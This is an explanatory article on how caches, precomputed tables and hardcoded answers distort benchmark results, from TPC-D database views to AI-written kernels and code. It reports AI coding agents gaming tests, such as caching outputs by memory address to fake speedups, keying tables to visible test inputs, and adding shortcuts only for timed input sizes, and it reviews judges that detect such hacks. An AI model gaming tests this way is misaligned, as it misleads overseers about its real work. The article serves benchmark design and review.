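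A kernel that matches the standard solution's time scores 0.5, and one that reaches the hardware limit scores 1. Suppose the limit is 50 microseconds and the standard solution takes 100. A kernel that actually does the computation in 75 microseconds scores 0.67. A program that copies a stored answer in 10 microseconds would score 50 / (−40 + 50) = 5, when no score should exceed 1. The researchers inspect any submission that runs faster than the limit.

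Such a time doesn't prove that the program has a cache, because the estimate depends only on the sizes of the inputs, and a kernel that takes advantage of repeated values could legitimately be faster. A program with a cache can also stay above the limit. If the task is to double every number in a long list, a kernel that computes the answer reads one list and writes another. Copying a stored answer takes just as much reading and writing, so the cache saves almost no time.

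### Caching and hardcoding in one category

*CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tests AI-written kernels for Huawei's Ascend processors on 53 operations, such as sorting and matrix multiplication. Its list of exploits has a single entry for "State caching or hard-coded outputs", which covers reusing old outputs, memorising the published test cases, and choosing an output by the identity of the input.

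The benchmark bans output caching outright, which makes sense as a rule for contestants because neither a cached nor a hardcoded answer shows how fast the kernel is. But the two exploits need different defences. Each operation has 20 public test cases and 80 hidden ones. The hidden cases catch hardcoded answers but not a cache filled while the program runs. The program can compute the answer to a hidden case the first time it receives it, then reuse that answer if the evaluator times the same input again.

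Gao and colleagues also offer an optional second check. After a program passes the first one, the evaluator generates new inputs, shifts their floating-point numbers by 0.01, and tests the program again. This can expose a cache with an unsound key, such as one that stores outputs under memory addresses. A cache with a complete key would still pass, because it would miss on the new inputs and compute the right answer. The default leaderboard runs don't include this check.

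Another rule helps more with sound caches. The benchmark gives credit for speed only if it observes the submitted kernel running on the processor. Speed accounts for half of the 100 points for each operation, so a program that returned stored answers without launching a kernel could get at most 50. A correct kernel that only matches the reference speed gets 75.

Counting the two exploits together also makes the results harder to interpret. Deleting the cache from a program that passes the origin test leaves a slower but working program, while deleting hardcoded answers may leave nothing that works. A combined count therefore doesn't distinguish agents that failed to write a working kernel from agents that wrote one and then avoided running it.

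### Cold and warm times

*Agentic Kernel Optimization*, a paper from the Chinese company Intellifusion, describes using coding agents to speed up three kernels for language models. In early runs, one kernel sometimes appeared to be over 1,000 times as fast as the reference code. The cache mentioned earlier caused this. It was keyed by the input's identity and worked because the testing program reused the same memory for its inputs. The final version, without this cache, was 93 times as fast as the reference.

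A 1,000-fold speedup can also come from a legitimate shortcut rather than caching. Another of the three kernels, which chooses the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens (pieces of text) from a sequence, was 1,101 times as fast as its reference. If the sequence has no more than 2,048 tokens, they all qualify, so the kernel returns them without computing any scores. This applied to 69 of the 128 test cases. The shortcut is just as fast on an input the program has never received.

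The rules in every agent's first prompt now forbid caches keyed by the input's identity, reuse of stored data between timed runs, and other shortcuts that depend on the particular test samples. They allow caches that would be useful in a real application. If a speedup depends on one, the agent must report the cold time, with an empty cache, separately from the warm time, when the cache already holds the answers.

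In the earlier example, the cold time is 10.001 ms, including the failed lookup, and the warm time is 0.001 ms. Anyone who knows both can work out the average for their own hit rate. The table compares this program with one that has no cache but uses a better algorithm:

| Hit rate | Cached program, average time | Better algorithm, no cache |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.001 ms | 2 ms |
| 50% | 5.001 ms | 2 ms |
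| 80% | 2.001 ms | 2 ms |
| 95% | 0.501 ms | 2 ms |
| 100% | 0.001 ms | 2 ms |

The cached program looks five times slower than its rival in a cold test and 2,000 times faster in a warm one. It is the better choice only if more than about 80% of inputs are repeats. A programmer could also add a cache to the rival's better algorithm, which would then average 1.001 ms at a hit rate of 50%.

The two times are not quite enough to decide, because the hit rate depends on how many answers the cache can hold as well as on the inputs.

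### MLPerf's ban on caching

MLPerf Inference is a benchmark for comparing how fast different hardware and software run trained AI models. Companies submit their own results, and other participants review them. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (Reddi, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) explains why the original rules banned caching, though it acknowledges that real services cache. It gives the example of Google Translate, which doesn't translate "I love you", one of its most frequent requests, from scratch every time.

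They banned caching to keep the evaluation simple, and they say it would be difficult to model realistically for two reasons. Hit rates differ greatly between applications, so no single rate would be right for everyone. The benchmark's data sets are also fairly small, so a large system could store the answers to all of them.

The speedup measured from a cache would depend heavily on the size of the data set. In the tests that simulate an online service, an image task requires 270,336 queries, and the testing software picks the image for each query at random. If the data set had 50,000 images, about 82% of the queries would repeat an earlier one, and a cache with very fast lookups would make the system 5.4 times as fast. With only 5,000 images, over 98% would be repeats, and the system would be 54 times as fast. The measured speedup would be ten times as large only because the organisers had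 picked a smaller data set.

Reddi and colleagues test for caching by measuring a system's speed twice, once with queries that are all different and once with repeated queries. If the repeated queries run significantly faster, the system is probably storing results, since a system that does the work afresh should be about equally fast both times.

This comparison can't detect answers that were in the system before the test began, because both sets of queries would then be cache hits. The organisers therefore also replace the standard data set with a custom one, for which the saved answers are no use, and compare both speed and accuracy.

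Auditors can also alter the model. *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (Jiang, updated October 2022) suggests removing a layer or adding an extra connection between layers. The submitter should then show that the altered model gives inaccurate results at a similar speed.

A damaged model should make more mistakes, so if the answers are still accurate, they are probably not coming from that model. Damaging the model barely changes the amount of work, so if the system becomes much slower, its earlier speed may have depended on answers stored for the original model. The method resembles the refill reading of the origin test because it changes the general path and checks whether the answers change too.

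The two tests detect different kinds of caching:

| Source of the answers | Repeated queries faster than unique ones? | Accuracy after altering the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh computation every time | no | falls |
| Cache that fills during the timed run | yes | falls |
| Answers saved from the original model | no | stays high |
| Answers computed just before timing starts | no | falls |

The last row looks the same as the first. The 2019 design let a system load its data into memory, warm up caches and do other preparation before the clock started. A system that broke the rules by computing all the answers at this stage would seem to pass both tests. A custom data set wouldn't expose it either, because the system would compute the new answers during loading. An auditor might find the problem by reading the code, which Jiang recommends as part of the audit, or by noticing that the system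 was faster than its hardware should allow.

### When real inputs repeat

A ban on caching makes systems easier to compare, but it also excludes real improvements. If many users of a translation service request the same translation, a cache saves computing time and gives them their answers sooner. A test with no repeated queries would not measure this benefit, so it would be as misleading for this service as a test that repeats a single query.

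Coding agents are a more recent example. At each turn, an agent sends the language model the whole conversation so far, including files and command output. The server has to process all this text before the model can reply. To save time, the server can keep the intermediate results for the prefix, the opening text that matches the previous request.

LMCache (2026), which develops caching software, reports that coding assistants reuse about 93–97% of the prefix from one turn to the next. vLLM (2026), whose software runs language models, likewise reports that the server has already processed almost all of the text in each request. Both have an interest in promoting caching, but the repetition follows from how agents work.

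If processing time were proportional to the amount of new text, 93% reuse would make this step 14 times as fast, and 97% would make it 33 times as fast. The server still computes a new reply at each turn, so it reuses intermediate results, not stored answers. The 2019 MLPerf rules banned both, so they would have ruled out this kind of reuse between queries.

A benchmark that leaves out such repetition can misrepresent how a system will perform. Georgia Tech Systems for AI Lab's *Agentic Workloads for Inference Evaluation* (2026) warns that a test of short chats may measure the wrong kind of use. The benchmark in NVIDIA's *InferenceX AgentX MVP Benchmark* instead replays recorded Claude Code sessions with the original timing of the requests, and testers must warm up the cache before measuring.

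Warming up the cache is reasonable here because the repetition comes from real use, whereas in the kernel benchmarks it comes from the timing loop. The recordings also partly answer the objection that hit rates are hard to model, since each session has its own pattern of repeats. MLPerf's organisers now have similar material. Workato, which contributed to a workload in the newer MLPerf Endpoints framework, says the workload has more than 900 sessions and 30,000 turns. A hit rate from recorded coding sessions still wouldn't apply to a translation service, so the original concern about differences between applications remains.

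Whether a cache distorts a measurement therefore depends on what the repeated runs represent. In a kernel benchmark, they are repeated measurements of the same work. When a language model is in use, its kernels mostly receive newly computed numbers, which rarely recur exactly, so a cache of complete outputs would seldom help. By contrast, a website that used the palindrome function to check the same few words all day would benefit from caching the results, and a programmer told only to make the function fast could reasonably add a cache.

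If the instructions don't mention caching, the measurement may be at fault rather than the program. The tester can often fix it by generating a new input of the same size for each timed run. This takes more preparation, and the times may vary more because some inputs may need more work than others. But a sound cache would no longer distort the result. In the example at the start of this section, the cached program would take 10.001 ms per run, and the tester would get a realistic cold time even without knowing about the cache.

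## Tables prepared for inputs known in advance

The origin test covers the values in a table but not the keys. An ordinary memo table gets its keys from the inputs that arrive while the program runs, but whoever writes a pre-filled table has to choose them beforehand. A programmer who knows which inputs the tests will use can choose exactly those. Database companies ran into this problem in the 1990s with a benchmark called TPC-D.

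### Materialized views and TPC-D

The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), an industry body that writes benchmarks for database systems, approved TPC-D in April 1995. The benchmark had 17 complex queries of the kind a company might run on its business records. According to *TPC Benchmark Status* (Shanley, 1999), it represented "ad hoc" use, in which people ask a database questions that nobody has prepared it for. But results are comparable only if every company running the benchmark uses the same queries, so all of them knew the questions in advance.

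They could therefore use materialized views, which are stored query results that the database keeps up to date. An administrator might define one like this:

```
CREATE MATERIALIZED VIEW monthly AS
SELECT brand, month, SUM(price) AS total
FROM sales
GROUP BY brand, month;
```

Suppose the sales table has a billion rows, one for each item sold. The database engine reads them all once and stores a total for each brand in each month in the view. With 500 brands and 60 months, the view has at most 30,000 rows. If a manager then asks for one brand's sales in one month, the engine needs only one of them. The manager's query doesn't have to mention the view, because the engine automatically uses the stored totals when they can answer a query. The view can't be used to answer a question about customers' ages, because it doesn't include customers.

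ESJ's *Hardware OEMs Release TPC Benchmarks Based on Shiloh* (1999) explains that whoever sets up a materialized view has to know what users will ask. In TPC-D, everyone knew the queries in advance. Shanley reports that the times for several queries fell "nearly to zero" because much of the work now took place while the database was loading.

The stored results pass the origin test because the engine computed them from the underlying data, with the same machinery it uses for any other query, and updates them when the data change. They were also useful outside the benchmark. Shanley writes that everyone who discussed the technique at the TPC agreed that it was valuable to customers, and that TPC-D had helped bring the technique about.

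TPC-D, though, no longer measured how well databases handle unexpected questions. *All's Fair?* (Otey, 1999) describes how Oracle offered $1 million to anyone who could show that Microsoft's SQL Server wasn't 100 times slower than Oracle's database on Query 5. Oracle took 71.5 seconds on a $10 million computer, with the help of materialized views, which SQL Server lacked. Microsoft missed the deadline but later answered the same business question in 1.075 seconds on a $600,000 machine. To do so, Microsoft used separate software for preparing summaries, which TPC-D did not allow. Neither time shows how long the database would have taken to answer a question without such preparation.

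### The split into TPC-H and TPC-R

In Nambiar and Poess, in *The Making of TPC-DS*, the TPC's verdict was that TPC-D was "effectively broken". In April 1999, it replaced the benchmark with two others, TPC-H and TPC-R. They used the same database and calculated their scores in the same way. They differed in what the administrator was supposed to know:

| | TPC-H | TPC-R |
|---|---|---|
| Type of use | ad hoc questions | regular business reports |
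| Does the administrator know the queries in advance? | no | yes |
| May the database store answers while loading? | no | yes |

The same materialized view was therefore against the rules in TPC-H and legitimate in TPC-R, although its values had the same origin in both.

Nambiar and Poess say that TPC-R never attracted any notable attention. They date its end to January 2006, but the TPC's page for the benchmark gives 1 January 2005. TPC-H is still in use, and the TPC's *Download Current Specs/Source* listed it as active in July 2026.

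TPC-H has weaknesses too. Its queries are public, so the rules have to require the administrator to act as if they were unknown. Nambiar and Poess point out that engineers can still tune a database's general machinery to suit those queries. They also note that real companies store summaries, which makes a complete ban unrealistic. Shanley reports that specialists at a TPC meeting made a similar point. They said that regular reports lead people to ask new questions, so most companies need a database that handles both.

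### Known and unknown queries in TPC-DS

A later benchmark, TPC-DS, combines the two assumptions. It models a retailer that sells through shops, a catalogue and a website. In the current specification, TPC (2024), the catalogue data, which make up 40% of the total, are for reporting queries, and the shop and website data are for ad hoc ones.

A company may create summaries for the catalogue much like the view above, as long as they contain no shop, website or stock data. For everything else, an extra structure may draw on only one table and hold little more than each row's identifier, its location and one further column from a short list of types. Price columns aren't on that list, so nobody can store sales totals for the shops.

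TPC-DS also hides part of each query. Its 99 queries are templates with gaps for details such as dates and product categories. A program fills the gaps using a random seed, a number that determines all its choices, and the seed is the time the database finished loading. Companies must create all their extra structures during loading, so they know the form of each query while they prepare, but not the details.

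One catalogue query, for example, compares the sales of individual items over about a month. Because the random seed determines which month is tested, a company needs a summary that works for any month rather than a stored answer for one. Such a summary would also help a real business whose reports change from month to month.

Choosing a query's details at random doesn't make it ad hoc, however. If a template asks for one brand's sales in one month, the view with 30,000 rows covers every possible brand and month, so TPC-DS also needs its restrictions on what a company can store.

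### A program that prepares for its tests

An AI model could write a program that uses its knowledge of the tests in the same way. Suppose the task is to count the prime numbers up to n, for any n from 1 to 1,000,000, and the model can see 40 test inputs:

```
def count_primes(n):                      # general path
    return sum(is_prime(k) for k in range(2, n + 1))

prepared = [48213, 907764, 15502, ...]    # the 40 visible inputs
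table = {n: count_primes(n) for n in prepared}

def answer(n):
    if n not in table:
        table[n] = count_primes(n)
    return table[n]
```

If is_prime is correct, the whole program is correct, on held-out inputs as well as visible ones. It contains no typed-in answers. The program computes every row of the table with its own general path each time it starts, so the table passes the origin test on the history, rerun and refill readings. But the choice of keys is useful only to someone who will run those 40 tests.

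If each count takes half a second, the preparation affects the timing as follows:

| Step | Memo table that starts empty | Table prepared for the visible tests |
|---|---|---|
| Loading the program | 0 s | 20 s |
| 40 visible inputs, once each | 20 s | almost 0 s |
| 40 new inputs, once each | 20 s | 20 s |

The total work on the visible tests is the same. If timing starts after loading, however, the prepared program appears to take almost no time, as the databases did in TPC-D. For a user with other inputs, the preparation only delays the start by 20 seconds.

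Preparation can also affect a score meant to measure only correctness. If each test has a time limit of a tenth of a second, the prepared program passes all the visible tests but fails new ones that take half a second.

Proving the program correct would not expose the problem, since the program returns the right answer for every input. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), an AI agent had to prove that its faster code was equivalent to the original. The researchers also withheld the timing inputs from the agent so that the speedups would reflect general improvements. The agent sped up 156 of the 189 functions in one set. One of the originals found square roots by trying 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the agent replaced this with an algorithm that ran 21 times as fast.

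Another solution is for a benchmark to let the agent measure its code on one set of inputs, then grade the code on another. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) does this with two secret random seeds. The scores an agent requests while it works use inputs from the first seed, and the final grade uses inputs from the second. The two sets don't overlap. As in TPC-DS, the programmer doesn't have the graded inputs until the preparation is over. Even if an agent recorded every input from its practice runs, a table with those keys would be no use in the final grading.

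A program can also favour the timed inputs without listing them. *PerfAgent* (2026) reviews 18 code changes that an automated judge had classed as reward hacking. One of them added a shortcut that runs only for very large inputs, like those in the timed test. The project's own correctness tests did not catch the hack. A special method for large inputs can be sensible, so this condition is weaker evidence of reward hacking than a list of 40 exact numbers. But such a shortcut still needs correctness tests with large inputs.

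### When the inputs are part of the task

Computing answers in advance is often good engineering when the inputs are known. A website can generate its most popular pages overnight, and a company can prepare the report its managers read every Monday. If someone asks a programmer to make a program fast for 40 particular inputs, a table of precomputed answers meets the request.

For *PERFOPT-Bench*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents slow but correct programs to speed up, and some of the first results were implausibly good. In one case, the agent had studied how the validation script ran the program, then rewritten the program to suit it. This resembles a standard technique in which developers record how people use a program and optimise it for that use. Cui and colleagues conclude that a benchmark must specify whether it measures speed on one fixed workload or on a family of workloads.

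TPC-R allows optimizations based on advance knowledge of the queries, while TPC-H does not. For a benchmark meant to measure performance across a family of inputs, Cui and colleagues propose that an improvement should persist when equivalent inputs replace the original ones. A prime counter that looks up answers prepared for the original inputs fails this test, but a better algorithm for counting primes would pass.

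### Counting the overlap

The keys themselves can show where they came from. Suppose someone chose 40 different keys at random from a million possible inputs, without having seen the 40 test inputs. Each key would have a 40 in 1,000,000 chance of matching a test, so the expected number of matches is

40 × 40 / 1,000,000 = 0.0016.

If 10,000 programmers each chose 40 keys like this, we would expect about 16 matches in total. The chance of even two matches in one table is about 1 in 800,000, and the chance of matching all 40 is about 1 in 10¹⁹². A full match therefore means that the keys were not chosen at random, and the obvious explanation is that the author copied them from the tests.

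In general, the expected number of matches is

(keys in the table × test inputs) / possible inputs.

It can be much higher when the table is large or the range is small:

| Possible inputs | Keys in the table | Test inputs | Expected matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 40 | 40 | 0.0016 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 40 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 40 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 40 | 40 | 32 |
| 31 | 31 | 10 | 10 |

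The last row describes the Fibonacci dictionary that Feng and colleagues found, if its inputs were limited to LeetCode's range. A table that covers every permitted input will include the inputs from any set of tests, so we can't tell from the overlap how the model chose the keys.

The best time to inspect the table is after the program has loaded but before it receives any input. The source code may not list the keys, because the program could read them from the test file when it starts. After the tests have run, even an ordinary memo table will contain all their inputs.

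### Innocent reasons for overlap

Programmers and testers often choose the same inputs. A table prepared for small numbers will match many tests, because testers like small numbers too. Both groups are also likely to choose boundary cases, such as 0, 1 and the largest permitted input. The program from *Countdown-Code* checked for two particular lists, one of which was [1, 2, 3], a list almost anyone might use as an example.

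The calculation should therefore leave out keys that have an obvious explanation. Suppose a table for the prime counter has the keys 0, 1, 2, 10, 1,000,000, 48,213, 907,764 and 15,502, and all eight are test inputs. The first five are weak evidence, but if the other three were chosen at random, the chance that all of them would be among the 40 test inputs is about 6 in 10¹⁴.

Examples in the specification are another common source of matches between stored inputs and visible tests. Programming problems often come with sample inputs, which the visible tests may reuse. In that case, a match shows that the author read the problem, as any author should. The program may store the samples for a good reason, such as checking its general algorithm against them at startup, or they may be harmless leftovers, as in the one successful solution of this kind in *X-Coder*.

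A table can also contain test inputs because both were drawn from the same real use. Suppose a translation service prepares answers to its 1,000 most common requests, which make up 30% of its traffic. If testers pick 40 requests at random from that traffic, about 12 will be in the table, even if the table's author never saw the tests. The table will also help with about 30% of future requests.

Held-out tests can help distinguish these explanations. If the testers split their inputs at random into 40 visible and 40 held-out ones, the translation table should match about 12 in each group. A table of small numbers should also match about as many visible inputs as held-out ones. A table copied from the visible tests would match all 40 visible inputs and, if the inputs were drawn from a large range, probably none of the held-out ones.

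This comparison depends on splitting the tests at random. If the visible tests are simple examples and the held-out ones use large numbers, a legitimate table of small inputs will also match far more visible tests than held-out ones.

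## Applying the origin test to AI-written code

A reviewer can make six checks on an AI-written program with stored answers. One compares the table's keys with the tests, and the other five show where the values come from and how the program behaves without them. Counting partitions is a good example for all six because the answers are hard to guess and fairly easy to check.

A partition of a whole number is a way of writing it as a sum of positive whole numbers, ignoring their order. The number 4 has five partitions: 4, 3 + 1, 2 + 2, 2 + 1 + 1 and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1. The number 10 has 42 partitions, the number 50 has 204,226 and the number 100 has 190,569,292. Suppose the specification asks for code that counts the partitions of any whole number from zero up, and the visible tests use 10, 50 and 100.

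This general path works for every permitted input:

```
def count(n):
    ways = [1] + [0] * n
    for part in range(1, n + 1):
        for total in range(part, n + 1):
            ways[total] += ways[total - part]
    return ways[n]
```

The list "ways" records how many ways there are to make each total from the parts allowed so far. At first no parts are allowed, so only the total 0 is possible. Each round of the outer loop then allows one more size of part. For n = 4, the list changes as follows:

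| Largest part allowed | Ways to make 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
|---|---|
| none | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 |

This takes n(n + 1)/2 additions, or 5,050 for n = 100. The function rebuilds the list on each call, so it never reuses results from earlier calls.

Four programs put a table in front of this function in the same way:

```
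def partitions(n):
    if n not in table:
        table[n] = count(n)
    return table[n]
```

They differ only in what the table contains at the start:

```
table = {}                                      # memoized function
table = {n: count(n) for n in range(101)}       # 0 to 100, on loading
table = {n: count(n) for n in [10, 50, 100]}    # test inputs, on loading
table = {10: 42, 50: 204226, 100: 190569292}    # literals, general path
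```

A fifth program has the same three literals but no count function, so it can only return table[n]. All five programs pass the visible tests.

### Finding what writes to the table

A reviewer can start by finding every line that puts a value into the table. In the partition programs, a search for "table" finds the opening line and `table[n] = count(n)`, and those lines show which values someone typed in. The reviewer also has to read `count`, because a function can itself contain typed-in answers, like the one in *Countdown-Code* that compared its input with [1, 2, 3].

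A simple search can miss a table that the program refers to by a second name, loads from a file or fills from compiled code. It can also miss a disguised value, such as 190569292 written as 190569291 + 1. A script that lists every number appearing in both the program and the tests will catch the undisguised values. If it finds 190569292, someone has almost certainly typed in an expected answer, whereas 42 could be there for many reasons.

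### Running without the table

The next check is to empty the table and run the visible tests again. The program should give the same answers, but more slowly. Four of the partition programs do, and the one that has only literals crashes.

This check is most useful when the general path is wrong. Suppose the outer loop in `count` used `range(1, n)` and stopped one step early. It would leave out the partition consisting of n alone, making every result from n = 1 upwards too small by 1. The visible tests would still pass with typed-in answers, but with an empty table the program would return 41, 204,225 and 190,569,291. If the general path is right, emptying the table can't distinguish typed-in rows from computed ones.

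The reviewer also has to empty the right store. *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran*, by an AI agent called Twinkle, describes a benchmark that emptied the wrong one. It was testing Twinkle's own entry in a contest to speed up eigendecomposition, a slow calculation on matrices. The benchmark cleared the graphics processor's hardware cache before each timed run, but the program stored its answers in an ordinary Python dictionary, which clearing the cache didn't affect. It is safer to delete any files the program has saved and restart it as a new process. If the program fills a table when it loads, the reviewer also has to disable the line that fills it.

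Emptying the table tests only the inputs the reviewer then runs. To check every row, the reviewer can run the general path for each key with lookup disabled and compare the result with the stored value. For the table from 0 to 100, this takes 101 calls to `count`. The comparison would find a wrong row for 73 even if no test used that input.

Recomputing the rows applies the rerun reading of the origin test, so literals pass if they are correct. It also can't reveal a mistake in the general path, because a wrong result stored from that path will match when the path produces it again.

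The origin test works only if the reviewer knows which input belongs to each row. Twinkle's program made its key from the input's shape and 256 sampled numbers, although one input contained about 168 million numbers. Nobody could rebuild that input from its key, so the reviewer would have to record each input when the program stores its result. A key like this also needs a separate check. Twinkle suggests changing only numbers that the key ignores. If the program still returns the old answer, the key is incomplete.

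### Trying new inputs

Running a program on inputs outside its table shows whether the general path exists and works. An input of 11 is enough for most of the partition programs, but the one with a table from 0 to 100 needs a larger input, such as 101. The program that has only literals crashes on both inputs.

The reviewer needs to know the right answers, preferably from a different method. Euler found a rule that gives each partition number from earlier ones. If p(n) is the number of partitions of n, then

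p(n) = p(n − 1) + p(n − 2) − p(n − 5) − p(n − 7) + p(n − 12) + p(n − 15) − …,

where the sum stops before the numbers in brackets become negative. For example, p(11) = p(10) + p(9) − p(6) − p(4) = 42 + 30 − 11 − 5 = 56. The rule gives 214,481,126 for p(101). A comparison with these values would expose the faulty loop even in the memoized program, whose stored rows agree with its own general path.

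Testing on new inputs won't expose a hardcoded answer if the right answer hardly depends on the input, as with the average of a million random numbers. Budanaz and colleagues found that a program that ignored its input had passed 18 of the tasks they adopted from other benchmarks for HPCAgent-Bench. They repaired the inputs and now automatically check every new task for this defect.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives two examples from KernelBench of how this can happen. One task applies softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1, and then takes the mean. For a list of 1,000 numbers, the answer is always 0.001. The other task subtracts 2 from each number and replaces negative results with 0, so if all the inputs are between 0 and 1, every output is 0.

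Even when the answer does depend on the input, new inputs from the usual source may be too similar to the old ones to expose an error. In another HPCAgent-Bench task, the program had to find the first number in a list that exceeded a threshold. The agents could read the input generator, which always put the only such number between 40% and 70% of the way along the list. Twelve final programs searched that stretch first, so they would be wrong whenever an earlier number also exceeded the threshold. Budanaz and colleagues caught them with a second generator, hidden from the agents, that always added an earlier match.

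### Comparing keys and times

The reviewer should compare the keys with the visible tests just after loading. At this point, the memoized program has no keys and the range table has 101 keys. The keys in the other three tables are exactly the test inputs.

How suspicious this match is depends on the numbers, as the overlap calculation in the previous section showed. Someone picking three different keys at random from 1 to 1,000 would have about a 1 in 166 million chance of getting 10, 50 and 100. But these are round numbers, and someone picking three different multiples of ten at random from 10 to 100 would have a 1 in 120 chance. A match would be more informative if the test inputs were numbers such as 37, 68 and 91.

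Lastly, the reviewer can compare cold and warm times. The memoized program does 5,050 additions the first time it receives 100 and none the second time. The programs that prepare their tables do their additions while loading, so the reviewer should time loading as well. Preparing the answers for 0 to 100 takes 171,700 additions, and preparing those for the three test inputs takes 6,380.

Cold and warm times can differ greatly. Twinkle's entry averaged 1.2 milliseconds with its cache, while the best version without one took 29.9. In an example from Budanaz and colleagues, a model's program for adding up a list appeared to be 5,309 times as fast as the standard version when the inputs stayed the same, but only 20 times as fast on new inputs. It had stored its result under the list's memory address and a few of its elements. Timing can't show where a stored answer came from, though, because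 looking up a typed-in number takes as long as looking up a computed one.

### Results for the five programs

| Check | Memoized function | 0 to 100 computed on loading | Test inputs computed on loading | Test literals and general path | Test literals alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the values | count | count | count | typed in, then count | typed in |
| Visible tests with an empty table | pass | pass | pass | pass | crash |
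| Stored rows recomputed | match | match | match | match | impossible |
| Input of 101 | right | right | right | right | crash |
| Keys before the first input | none | 0 to 100 | 10, 50, 100 | 10, 50, 100 | 10, 50, 100 |
| Additions on loading | 0 | 171,700 | 6,380 | 0 | 0 |
| Additions for a first call with 100 | 5,050 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Additions for a first call with 101 | 5,151 | 5,151 | 5,151 | 5,151 | crash |
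| Origin test | pass | pass | pass | fail on history, pass on rerun | fail |
| Verdict | accept | accept | disputed | disputed | reject |

The program that computes answers for the test inputs when it loads works like the prime counter in the previous section. If the tests measure only correctness and have generous time limits, this precomputation does little harm. If the timing excludes loading, a reviewer should reject the timing result, but may still want to keep the program and replace its opening line with an empty table.

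The program with literals beside a correct general path is like the one successful solution with stored answers in *X-Coder*. Deleting the literals and rerunning the tests shows whether a program that combines the two needed them to pass. If it now fails, the literals masked a fault in the general path.

The verdict on this program also depends on why someone is reviewing it. Someone who wants to use the code can accept it once the literals are removed. But a researcher counting how often a model hardcodes answers should probably include it, because the model typed in the expected outputs, whether or not it needed them.

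### When the checks are difficult

Some general paths are too slow to rerun. A common recursive method for counting partitions uses the rule

ways(n, m) = ways(n, m − 1) + ways(n − m, m),

where m is the largest part allowed. With memoization, this is fast. But if the reviewer disables lookup completely, each partition of n leads to its own call that returns 1, so computing the answer for 100 takes more than 190 million calls. The solution is to start with an empty table and let the function reuse results from the same fresh run. The old rows then can't affect the answer, and the recursion stays fast.

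If a fresh run would take days, the reviewer can recompute a random sample of rows or check the answers in another way. Checking a result is often much easier than finding it. The checker in Twinkle's contest multiplies the returned matrices together and compares the product with the input instead of repeating the eigendecomposition. For partitions, the reviewer can use Euler's rule to check the row for 100 by adding and subtracting 16 earlier rows.

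Recomputing a stored value is not a reliable test of its origin when the function uses random numbers. A memoized function that rolls a die keeps returning its first roll, so recomputing it will usually give a different number even though the general path produced the stored one. Fixing the random seed makes the comparison possible, but such a function normally shouldn't have a cache.

Checking approximate results requires a tolerance, which may also let wrong answers through. Budanaz and colleagues tested their tolerance by damaging correct outputs in 17 ways. On their scientific programs, up to 7.0% of the damaged outputs passed when the tolerance was applied to each number separately. Adding a limit on the total error reduced this to at most 3.2%.

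A table may also come from an outside tool. If the repository includes the generator, as zlib's does, the reviewer can run it and compare the output. AI agents often compute values in a temporary script, paste them into the program and delete the script. The finished code then looks the same as code with values copied from the tests. A log of the agent's commands can show whether the agent ran a general calculation or opened the file of expected outputs. Without a log or a generator, the reviewer has to check each row independently.

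Finally, the code may be too long to read, as with the compilers tested in SpecBench. Most of the six checks can still work because they involve running the program, but someone first has to find the tables. This is one reason benchmark developers now use language models as judges.

### Evidence on automated judges

Four projects have published figures on detecting reward hacking in code, but none measured how accurately its method classifies caches. They also differ on whether caching is a hack.

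GSO's judge, HackDetector, examines code changes that AI models wrote to speed up existing software (Shetty and Jain, 2025). For each change, it collects the relevant tests, an expert's solution, the model's solution and a short set of criteria for telling an improvement from a hack. It then asks GPT-5 the same question several times and takes the majority verdict. The confidence score is the share of answers that agree with the majority.

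Asking the model the same question several times and taking the majority answer reduces random errors. If each answer were independently right 80% of the time, a majority of five would be right 94% of the time. But the errors may not be independent, because every answer comes from the same model with the same criteria. If the criteria led the model to wrongly reject all caches, more votes would not help.

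HackDetector classed 30% of the models' attempts as hacks on average, and 18% of all attempts were hacks that passed the correctness tests. Shetty and Jain list memoizing calls among the methods that models used to fake speedups, but they don't give a separate count. They refined HackDetector by manually checking hundreds of the hacks it flagged. This can reveal false alarms but not missed hacks, and they don't report an error rate.

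*EvilGenie* compares held-out tests and model judges more directly. In Gabor and colleagues' agent runs, 14 solutions passed every visible test but failed a held-out one. On inspection, seven were reward hacks and three were "heuristic" solutions, which used shortcuts that don't solve the whole problem. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three more heuristic solutions passed the held-out tests as well.

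The researchers gave the model judges the problem and the finished code, but not the tests. They then compared the verdicts with their own on 308 solutions by Codex and Claude Code, 12 of which were reward hacks:

| Judge | False alarms, ordinary problems | Missed hacks, ordinary problems | False alarms, defective tests | Missed hacks, defective tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
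| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Gabor and colleagues conclude that model judges work better than held-out tests, and the difference is clear on ordinary problems. But 12 hacks are too few to rank the better judges. The researchers also mainly reviewed solutions that at least one method had flagged, so a hack that every method missed would count as legitimate.

One of GPT-5's false alarms is similar to the partition program with literals and a general path. The tests required a particular number of decimal places for each answer, with no consistent rule. Claude's program calculated the answer, checked whether it was close to one of several literals and, if so, printed that literal. GPT-5 flagged this as reward hacking. Gabor and colleagues disagreed, because the program had solved the problem and used the literals only to format the output.

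They warn that precomputing common or difficult cases can look like hardcoding, and they tell the judges in their instructions that returning precomputed answers may be a valid optimization. But they don't report how often the judges got such cases right.

In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested whether judges detect reward hacking better when they can compare several conversations. Their benchmark, TRACE, has 517 conversations between a user and a coding agent, 249 of them free of reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the conversations, and three software engineers checked them. Judges saw the conversations one at a time or in groups of five or ten.

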